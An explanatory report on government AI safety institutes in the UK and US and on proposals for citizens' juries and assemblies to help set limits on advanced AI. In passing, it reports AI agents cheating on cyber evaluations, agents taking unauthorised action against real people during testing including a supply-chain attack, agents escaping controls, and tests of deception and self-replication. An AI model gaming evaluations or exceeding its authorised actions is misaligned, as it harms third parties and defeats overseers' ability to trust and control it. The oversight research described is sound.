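# Citizen participation in AI oversight: citizens' juries, public engagement and AI safety institutes

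## What AI safety institutes do and how a citizens' jury works

Citizen participation in AI oversight means giving ordinary people a say in how governments test advanced AI and which of its risks are acceptable. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes to do the testing. Specialists, officials and companies shape nearly all of that work. Proposals to involve the public rely mainly on citizens' juries, in which small groups of people chosen by lottery hear evidence for several days and then answer a set question.

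### Why governments wanted their own testers

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Most of these institutes have no power to regulate. The UK and the US launched the first two in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called that release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). She gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise.

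Companies already tested their own AI models, but they had no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Publicly funded testers would be free of commercial pressure. Some tests also require knowledge that governments guard closely. For example, checking whether a chatbot gives real help towards a chemical weapon requires knowing what real help would look like. So the UK government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team with an initial £100 million, into a permanent institute to evaluate AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, officials, academics and the public.

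The American institute had a similar brief. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS hoped that such institutes might become for AI what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is for cars, a public crash-tester whose ratings buyers trust. The comparison is generous because the highway agency also sets national safety standards, a contrast Garance Burke drew in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Neither the British nor the American institute can set such standards for AI.

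### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, a model answers hundreds of questions and is scored automatically. More complex evaluations give the model tools and a task. AISI, the UK institute, has built two simulated computer networks and measured how far seven models got in attacking them. Its researchers also look for ways around the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with something dangerous.

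The UK government named four areas for the early tests:

- help to people who want to do harm, for instance with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons
- harm to society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself

The scores need a lot of interpretation. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes with the amount of computing power the tester allows it, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated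 in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluations therefore depend on people's judgments about which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test, and which results are unacceptable.

### How the institutes get hold of models

Most of the leading models run on their makers' own computers, so an institute that wants to test one before release needs the maker's consent. In Britain, the leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. AISI has since announced partnerships with individual companies, including a wider agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026. In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies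 to voluntarily submit models*. Institutes can test open-weight models without asking, because their developers publish them for anyone to download.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the American arrangement more structure without making it compulsory. Under the order, a developer may submit a model for testing. If officials class it as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. Earlier drafts had 90 days. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the process, while NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that the order expressly creates no licensing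 or preclearance requirement. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What the UK institute cannot do

The UK government wrote in AISI's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". AISI does not certify any system as safe, its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and it takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. If its scientists find that a new model gives dangerous help to would-be poisoners, they can tell the developer, ministers and, where it is safe, the public, but someone else would have to stop the release.

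The same paper suggested platforms for collecting public input on risk, but AISI cannot give a jury that advises it powers that AISI itself lacks. The jury could influence what AISI tests, how it reports its findings, or what ministers do with them. Banning a model would require a jury commissioned by a different body, or a new law.

### New names, and the position in late 2026

The UK and US institutes have both changed names. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, though the term covers the same technologies (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*).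 By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of the order.

The institutes also have an international network, which the US commerce secretary launched in May 2024. Its first ten members were the US, the UK, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met under the new name in Seoul in July 2026. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, though Australia still has an AI Safety Institute.

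The two founding institutes are now very different. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. During a routine cyber evaluation this year, AI agents it was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security arrangements, and in October published an inquiry into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on).

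CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA carried a report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute unwelcome findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and prominence. Its remit has also shifted towards industry. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government and lists its tasks, which include guarding American technology against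 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries.

CAISSI still issues guidance. In October it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents escape their controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov summarised the practices in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But a body in this position is an unreliable host for any public exercise that depends on an independent sponsor and a published reply.

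AISI's leaders come from the intelligence agency GCHQ, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its advisory board comes from national security and machine learning. They are well qualified to judge whether a model can hack into a bank, but it is much less clear that they should decide how much of that risk everyone else should live with. A citizens' jury could help make that decision.

### A citizens' jury from the first letter to the reply

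Citizens' juries date from the early 1970s, when Ned Crosby in the United States and Peter Dienel in Germany separately developed much the same idea. Crosby took his name for it from the courts. As in a court, ordinary people chosen by lottery hear witnesses and reach a verdict, but these jurors are volunteers, they need not be unanimous, and their verdict is rarely binding. A jury typically has 12 to 30 members. Choosing people by lottery is called *sortition*, and a *mini-public* is any group formed this way to learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgement.

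Suppose the department that oversees AISI is worried about AI systems that can find and exploit security flaws in software without human help. It decides to consult a citizens' jury of 24 people.

The department is the **commissioning body**, which means it pays for the jury and commits to using the result. It hires an independent organisation to run the jury, because neither the jurors nor anyone else will take it seriously if they suspect that officials have rigged it.

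Next, the department asks the jury a **question**: "Who should be able to use an AI system that can break into computers by itself, and what should its developer have to show first?" The wording matters a lot, because if the department had asked how Britain can get the most out of such systems, it would have assumed that people should have them.

An **oversight group** of eight people checks the question, the briefing papers and the list of witnesses for bias. Its members are chosen because they disagree with one another. In this case they include someone from an AI company, a civil liberties lawyer, a security researcher and a manager from a hospital that hackers once shut down. If they all accept the witness list, the jurors have some reason to trust it.

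For the **lottery**, the organisers draw 10,000 home addresses at random and send each an invitation letter. Any adult who lives at one of these addresses may volunteer by filling in a short form about their age, sex, region, ethnic background, education and general attitude to AI. Three hundred people volunteer, or three for every 100 letters.

Those 300 volunteers are not a cross-section of the country. If 180 of them, or 60 per cent, have a degree, compared with a third of all adults, a simple random draw of 24 names would seat about 14 graduates on average. The organisers therefore use **stratified selection**, in which they fix the make-up of the jury first and then draw names to fit it. In this example, they reserve 8 seats for graduates and 16 for everyone else. Each graduate volunteer then has an 8 in 180 chance of a seat, about 4 per cent, and each non-graduate has a 16 in 120 chance,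 about 13 per cent. The organisers set quotas for the other traits too, and a computer picks at random among the sets of 24 people that satisfy all the quotas. The form includes the attitude question because people who love or dread AI may be more likely to answer a letter about it.

So 10,000 letters have produced 24 jurors. Quotas correct for the traits on the form, but they may not correct for other differences between people who answer such letters and people who throw them away. In any case, 24 is a very small sample.

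**Payment** is £400 per juror for four days over two weekends, or £9,600 for the whole jury, plus travel and childcare. Without it, the jury would lose people who can't afford to give up a shift, and quotas for age or region wouldn't correct for their absence.

On the first weekend, the jurors hear **witnesses**. An evaluator from AISI explains how such a system works and what tests can and can't detect, but makes no recommendation. They then hear from people who want different things. A company's head of security argues for wide release because network defenders need the tool as much as attackers do. A researcher wants only government-vetted organisations to have access. The hospital manager describes the week when the screens went dark. Jurors work out their questions in small groups before questioning the witnesses, and they may ask for a witness the organisers left out. These jurors ask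 for someone who runs a small software firm, and hear her the following weekend.

The jurors spend most of the second weekend in **facilitated discussion**, at three tables of eight. Each table has a facilitator who offers no opinion on the question and whose main task is to stop the most confident jurors from doing all the talking. The jurors change tables, compare drafts and argue about wording.

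On the last afternoon the jurors **vote** on their written recommendations. Twenty-one of the 24 want an independent test before any release. They split 14 to 10 on whether only vetted organisations should have access, and the ten write a paragraph giving their reasons. A report that printed only the majority view would leave out useful information, because a minister ought to treat a 21 to 3 vote quite differently from a 14 to 10 vote.

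The last step is the commissioner's **reply**. The department promised at the outset to answer every recommendation in writing within three months and to give reasons for any it rejects. It accepts the independent test in principle, says that making it compulsory would need a new law, and rejects the limit on access. It is free to do this because the jury's recommendations are only advice, and the jury can hold the department only to its promise of a reply.

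### How a jury differs from its neighbours

People often use "citizens' jury" for any event where the public gets a say, but these events differ greatly, and the differences affect what conclusions their results can support.

| Method | Who takes part | How long | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | Typically 12 to 30 people, by stratified lottery | Several days | Recommendations on a set question, usually with reasons or votes |
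| Citizens' assembly | Typically 50 to 150 people or more, by stratified lottery | Several sessions over weeks or months | A longer set of recommendations, often on a broad area of policy |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of a few hundred | Usually a weekend | Each person's answers to the same questionnaire before and after discussion |
| Opinion survey | Often 1,000 people or more, as a sample of the population | Minutes | The share of people who hold each view |
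| Stakeholder consultation | Organisations and individuals with an interest in the matter | Usually weeks or months to respond | Submissions, and often an official summary of them |

A citizens' assembly is larger than a jury, has more time and usually covers a wider subject. The deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, also selects participants by lottery and gives them briefing papers, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts, but they never have to agree on anything. Fishkin wanted to know what individuals would think if they had enough time and information, so the poll measures how the percentage holding each view changes. Jury members, however, have to bargain over a common text. An ordinary survey gives people no new information and no time to reconsider, so it is fine for finding out what the public thinks now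 but much less useful on a question that most people have never met.

Stakeholder consultation selects people for their interest in the matter, whereas a jury selects them by chance. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, which Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) wrote for the Council of Europe, proposes that a team with an AI project first analyse who its stakeholders are and then choose how to engage them. Other consultations invite comments from anyone. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI opened one on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), also known as SP 2400-801, and it will take comments until 22 February. The draft is about measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives someone attempting a task. The people who respond will mostly be those who already knew about the document.

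## What public involvement the institutes have had so far

When the UK government set up its institute in November 2023, the founding paper listed "platforms to solicit collective input and participation in model training and risk assessment" among the tools AISI might develop. The government also suggested "processes that enable broader input into core development decisions" and a clear way for the public to report harm from AI systems already in use.

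Several thousand people might use a platform of this sort to propose and vote on rules that a developer would then train its chatbot to follow. Or they might use it to say which possible harms worry them most, so that testers could start with those. The government mentioned the platforms only as possible examples and described the processes as a project that AISI "may pursue", so it promised neither.

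Three years on, the AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't announced any such tool. Its blog runs from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, and no title or summary on it mentions a citizens' jury, a public panel, a public consultation or a platform for collective input. AISI may have done something that it never wrote up, since its *Our Research Agenda* (2025) leaves out some methods as too sensitive to publish, but it is unlikely to have kept a public consultation secret.

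The nearest thing to the reporting process is work from September 2025, in which AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre looked at whether the methods security researchers use to report software flaws could also work for AI safeguards. This work concerns people who find a way round a chatbot's defences, rather than, for example, a parent whose child has come to harm after talking to one.

### Studying the public, informing it and giving it a say

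Nearly all of AISI's known dealings with the public involve studying or informing people, which is easily mistaken for participation. People have a say only when a decision-maker asks for their judgement and is willing to act on it. With attachment to chatbots, for example, AISI can study people by running an experiment that measures how attached they become, and inform the public by publishing the result. It can give people a say by asking a group of them how much attachment is too much and then testing models against their answer.

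The AI Security Institute's Human Influence researchers, for example, run laboratory studies of how AI systems persuade and deceive. In one study the institute describes, a player has to work out another player's gender through a text chat, and either player may be a chatbot. The researchers collect data on how easily a machine can fool the human players, but don't ask them how much deception a government should tolerate.

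The AI Security Institute has informed the public by publishing its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of tests. Success rates in its tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. More than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A citizens' jury would need this sort of material, but readers alarmed by these figures have no obvious place to raise their concerns.

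### The Collective Intelligence Project at AISI

For a while, AISI had specialists in public participation. In September 2023 its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would join it on secondment. They had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that develops ways for large groups of people to steer new technology. Their job at the taskforce was to help develop "a range of social evaluations for frontier models", which are tests of AI systems, and did not include organising juries.

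The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says it founded two teams at the institute, Societal Impacts and AI and Democracy, and staffed them at the start of 2024. Its review of that year, *2024*, also lists "closing out our time" at the institute, without giving a reason. The only output it mentions from the teams is work on anthropomorphism (making machines seem human) that CIP helped to lead. Siddarth and Huang also co-wrote *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) with many others, but they gave CIP as their affiliation, so the paper isn't evidence of what the AI and Democracy team did.

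The anthropomorphism work is probably the survey in the AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* (2024). AISI and the polling company Deltapoll surveyed a roughly representative sample of 1,583 UK adults. AISI wanted to help ensure that what counts as safe behaviour "isn't decided by researchers or policymakers alone", which is the closest it has come to arguing for a citizens' jury. Sixty-one per cent of respondents opposed chatbots expressing emotions such as joy or loneliness, and 19% thought it was fine. In customer service, 68% wanted it to be clear whether they were dealing with a human or a machine.

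The survey was carefully designed. People tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, so half the respondents saw each statement in one wording and half saw it in the opposite wording. But surveys are least useful on unfamiliar questions, and many respondents had no view on some of these. "Neither agree nor disagree / don't know" was the most common answer to three of the four questions about whether chatbots may claim to have beliefs or feelings, and to all four about whether a chatbot can be to blame for what it says.

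Nobody had to act on the answers to the 2024 survey, either. AISI said it would keep working with developers to reduce harm and invited feedback, but it didn't commit to changing any of its tests. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. Most survey respondents had wanted this kind of disclosure. The survey may have influenced the benchmark, but AISI's summary mentions only that the benchmark draws on how real users ask the question.

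The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has built a platform similar to the one in the founding paper, but outside government. The platform, Community Models, lets a community discuss and set out its own principles, then adjusts an AI model to fit them. In a pilot of its Global Dialogues project, CIP collected answers from 1,200 people in 68 countries. CIP estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1 million to $2 million. AISI could afford one, since even the higher figure would be only a few per cent of its annual budget.

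### After the turn to security

When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he also narrowed its remit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that AISI would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was handling through other programmes. He added that the change brought AISI "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He may have been right, but he cited no survey, consultation or other evidence of what the public expected.

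The Independent reported that Kyle also insisted the institute's work "won't change", although its remit had until then covered the wider effects of AI on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, disagreed with the new focus. He warned of a "real risk" that failing to act on problems like bias would turn public opinion against AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

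It is unclear what happened to the two teams that CIP founded. AISI has not announced on its blog that either has closed, but neither name is among the six areas of risk in its 2025 research agenda. One of those areas, Human Influence, covers some of the same subjects. Its researchers published a study of chatbots and voters in September 2025 and another on persuasion that December.

Societal Resilience, another of the six areas, was new in 2025. Its team monitors how people and organisations use AI, and in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* (2025) it named four priorities:

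- critical services that depend too heavily on AI
- emotional dependence on chatbots
- fraud and other crime
- instability in the financial system

The team picked harms that it judged serious and thought it could track and reduce. The researchers decided themselves which harms were serious enough to come first, which is partly a question of values.

The outsiders who influence AISI's work are mostly specialists. According to its research agenda, AISI may add topics after consulting "subject matter experts" and in light of government priorities. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* (2025) describes how AISI awarded grants of up to £200,000 to 20 projects on protecting society from AI risks. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. None of the 20 titles is about public participation,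 although the programme includes AI risk training for union workers. In September 2024 AISI also announced an invitation-only conference for AI companies and researchers on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out their risk thresholds.

Since the renaming, even MPs have had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked in July to see AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and had waited almost two months for a response. AISI then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. This may have been just poor scheduling, but the public holds a body like AISI to account mainly through Parliament.

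### The American listening session

On 13 September 2024, leaders and staff of the US institute met outsiders at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. They wanted advice, mainly on how to benchmark models, assess their risks and test them, before the international network's first meeting that November.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 participating organisations, including the host. Six are universities, and others include the think tank RAND, the Mozilla Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Three came from outside the US, one each from the UK, Senegal and South Africa. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, was perhaps the closest to people affected by automated decisions. The hosts called the session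 an "expert consultation", and nobody seems to have attended simply as a member of the public, since the list contains only organisations.

The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps a researcher speak frankly about a company that funds her field. It also means outsiders can't tell which organisation wanted what, or how many others agreed. The published summary contains themes and recommendations, including a call to involve a wider range of groups, but no votes and no reply from the US institute.

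The American centre's current call for comments on measuring uplift is open to anyone, unlike the Princeton session. There may be other American exercises besides these two. This report has not examined what the EU AI Office and the institutes of Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia have done to involve their publics, and the British case is no reason to assume they have done nothing.

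### Elsewhere in Britain

Answering a question at the Alan Turing Institute's AI UK conference in 2024, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said she wasn't aware of any consultation process that would give the public a meaningful say on AI, and that one would be "very interesting", according to Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*. James Scott, an adviser to the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, told the same conference that engagement often comes after officials have taken the key decisions. An advocacy group organised the People's Panel on AI, which met at the time of the Bletchley summit.

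British officials have since put more effort into finding out what people think. The fourth wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey reached over 5,000 people, and the government has also run a public dialogue on the skills people need to use AI. Both could inform policy, but neither was about the dangers that AISI tests for.

In 2025, the innovation charity Nesta ran a pilot, described in its *public ai assurance*, in which 281 members of the public and social care users judged two AI tools across 36 workshops. One was Magic Notes, which cuts paperwork for social workers. The other was Consult, which a government team built to analyse public responses to consultations. Each tool received a label summarising how much confidence the participants had in it. This is closer to AISI's work than any survey, because the participants judged particular AI systems, but the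 risks were far more ordinary than a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought 99 people together for a day to draw up proposals on AI for the Scottish and UK governments. It described the event as a stakeholder assembly, so the participants weren't a random sample of the public either. But the event led to a call for governments to convene a citizens' assembly, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

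## The case for letting randomly chosen citizens set limits on advanced AI

The people who met in Edinburgh asked governments to convene a citizens' assembly on AI. Several academics and campaigners have gone further, proposing that such an assembly decide how fast companies may build the most advanced systems and what they should never build. Most of them want citizens to share these decisions with ministers and scientists, not to take them over. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, discussed on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026) why AI's purpose and limits shouldn't be left solely to elected officials, technical experts and the companies.

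### Why ordinary people, and why a lottery

Suppose evaluators find that a new model would bring a cancer treatment forward by two years, but would also raise the yearly chance of a deliberately engineered epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Biologists can argue about whether these invented figures are right, but knowing biology gives them no more authority than a bus driver to decide whether the treatment is worth the extra risk. Developers now mostly make that decision themselves. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but they have no common benchmark.

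The people who bear the risk also had no part in taking it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. These are personal judgments, and nobody has a good way to check them. But even if they are ten times too high, people normally expect to be asked about a 1% chance of being killed, including people who have never used a chatbot. Nobody can ask eight billion people individually for their consent, but a lottery at least gives each of them a similar chance of being invited.

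Another argument is that the people who decide now have their own interests at stake. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a race in which even worried developers are afraid to slow down because a rival company or country could pull ahead. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that a few private firms are in effect writing the rules of American political life without citizens. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) similarly objects that the same small group of people often decides behind closed doors how AI systems should behave.

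Governments have their own reasons to want AI development to continue, above all the fear of losing to another government, and those reasons might get stronger. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*, worry that once AI can do people's work, the powerful will have less reason to invest in people, much as rulers with oil money can ignore their citizens. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a personal blog post that replies to them, proposes sortition as a defence against capture by powerful interests. This might work because jurors have no election to win. Lobbyists also can't spend years cultivating jurors before anyone knows who will be chosen, though they can still lobby whoever writes the briefing papers.

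These arguments make a good case for involving the public, but they don't yet show why participants should be chosen by lottery. A referendum would also let people decide about values, as would a vote in Parliament, whose members are elected to make this kind of choice. Advocates of a lottery reply that few voters have had the time or reason to think about what an AI company should have to prove before a launch, whereas members of an assembly would have both. Two separate objections are that members might not be able to follow the technical evidence and that governments might not be able to show it to them safely.

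Lay people have set limits on a frightening technology before. In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA, the splicing of one species' genes into another. The mayor feared a plague, and the city convened a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead with safeguards very similar to those scientists had recommended the year before, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

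The board is decent evidence that non-specialists can hear rival experts and reach a sensible decision, but weaker evidence for sortition, because a board that included a former mayor was hardly a random sample. The Observer also credits the board's clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology, though having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped. Cambridge had an advantage that no AI assembly would have, because the laboratory was going to be in the city. A company that disliked one city's rules on AI could train its models elsewhere.

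### The proposals compared

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposes one global assembly and many local ones. Andrew Sorota was then a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. The global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights, and the local ones would turn these into policies for their own countries. The UN would commission the process because it has the best claim to legitimacy across borders. Separate groups, including AI leaders and specialists in participation, would design and run it, and former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern it.

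A global assembly isn't the only possibility. After interviews and workshops in mid-2024, Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out five options:

- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly considers AI
- organisers hold a series of dialogues in different parts of the world
- a large number of people take part through technology that gathers and combines their views
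- existing deliberative bodies take on AI as one of their topics

The first and last of these are much less ambitious than the second. They would attach citizens to something that already has a budget and an audience, so they could start sooner, but somebody else would have chosen most of the agenda. An independent assembly could set its own agenda but would have to find someone willing to act on its conclusions.

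The Citizens' Track, a campaign launched in 2026, supports local "community assemblies" on AI and wants to connect them to international meetings. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), by Davies and three co-authors, asks the leaders of those meetings to create "docking points", set occasions for officials to hear evidence from public deliberations and respond to it. The proposal is aimed at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and the AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

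The model comes from climate policy. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argued that a permanent global assembly could educate millions of people and counterbalance the race between nations. They said one was already being set up, focusing first on climate. A citizens' track on climate followed at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). The AI version, the Citizens' Track on AI, is at an early stage. It lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly among its supporters, but its secretariat is interim, and in September it was still designing a toolkit for the community assemblies.

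Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a more compact American design. A representative council of 100 people would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on how AI works. They would choose three "constitutions", the written principles that a company trains its model to follow, from a pool that includes some drafted by the leading AI companies. Federal procurement would give companies a reason to comply with the choice, since they would not want to lose the government as a customer.

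| Proposal | Members | Question | Who convenes it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and colleagues, 2023 | A global assembly and local ones, with random selection | What are the boundaries of AI, and what rights should people have? | The UN | A bill of rights to inform AI's development |
| Landemore's three tiers, 2026 | AI users, then participants in live online discussions, then citizens' assemblies | What is AI for, what should it never do, and who should govern it? | AI companies first, governments and the UN later | Moral and reputational pressure |
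| Citizens' Track, 2026 | Members of community assemblies and global deliberations | What do affected communities want from AI and its governance? | Local groups, linked to the UN dialogue and AI summits | A hearing at "docking points" |
| Council of 100, 2026 | A representative group from across the US | Which three constitutions for AI models are best? | A national body, briefed with CAISI's help | A choice backed by federal purchasing |

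Citizens have less power when the question is broader. The council of 100 is the only body in the table whose decision would directly cost a company anything, but its members could only choose between constitutions, not write them. If every constitution in the pool allowed a company to release new models as fast as it liked, the members would have no way to object.

Three months of training would answer the complaint that ordinary people don't know enough about AI. But the longer members serve, the more time lobbyists have to get to know them, and the fewer people with jobs and children can take part. The proposal also gives CAISI (now CAISSI) a central role in compiling and vetting the training material, despite doubts about the centre's independence.

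Pull the Plug, a campaign group, makes the boldest demand on power. It wants citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions are binding.

### Asking a billion people through their chatbots

Landemore's more recent plan starts without a lottery. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now on AI. The next month, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore objected that society appeared in the statement only as a beneficiary. She would still prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible but fears there isn't time, so she proposed three tiers that run at different speeds.

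In the first tier, AI companies would use their own models to ask people what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users, and Google's and Meta's assistants each have roughly as many. The models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution within months, and the results could be broken down by region to show disagreements. Landemore expects, for example, more emphasis on individual privacy in the West and more on development in Africa and India.

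In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other live online, with AI facilitators, and correct the reasons the models had supplied. The third tier would be a full set of local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. If there isn't time for the later tiers, the first draft would still be available.

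Experiments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have shown that parts of this are technically possible. Landemore accepts that the participants may not represent humanity and that their document would have "limited legitimacy". Having a huge number of participants doesn't make them representative. Suppose a billion of the world's eight billion people take part, and 60% of them favour faster AI development, while only 30% of everyone else does. The consultation would show 60% support when the true figure for humanity is about 34%, and another hundred million answers from the same sort of people wouldn't bring the result any closer. A properly drawn sample of 1,000 people would be much more accurate.

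Landemore replies that democratic constitutions have started with exclusions at least this serious, since men wrote most of the early ones for men, and that later generations corrected them. This is true, but the corrections took a very long time. She wants to hurry because some decisions about AI may be impossible to undo, and a later, fairer assembly couldn't correct those.

The summaries have their own bias. The Economist compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. Landemore reports that the models often held more extreme views than the average respondent, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society. They also tended to narrow the range of human moral opinion. Such a model might summarize a farmer's religious objection to AI companions as a concern about "wellbeing" without anyone noticing. Noema's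 *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, a commentary on her plan, attributes this bias to limits in the models' training data and concludes that the models can't represent humanity's interests by themselves.

It would also be hard to check how millions of answers became one text. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft and keeping a record of their disagreements, but she concedes that a few companies would still control all the models. That control seems the most serious problem with the first tier. The case for involving citizens starts from the fact that AI companies have interests of their own, yet here the companies would ask the questions, collect the answers and write the summary. An independent body could do some of this, and it could publish the answers (with names removed) so that outsiders could produce rival summaries. Even then, the first tier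 would be closer to a very large opinion survey than to a citizens' jury, because deliberation and random selection come only in later parts of the plan, which may never happen.

### Pacing AI as a stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, similar to what an employee has. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise about access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

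Eleven days after Amodei's essay, Landemore and Tang (2026) used game theory in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* to explain why everyone doesn't just slow down. They describe a race between companies inside a race between the US and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the race between companies.

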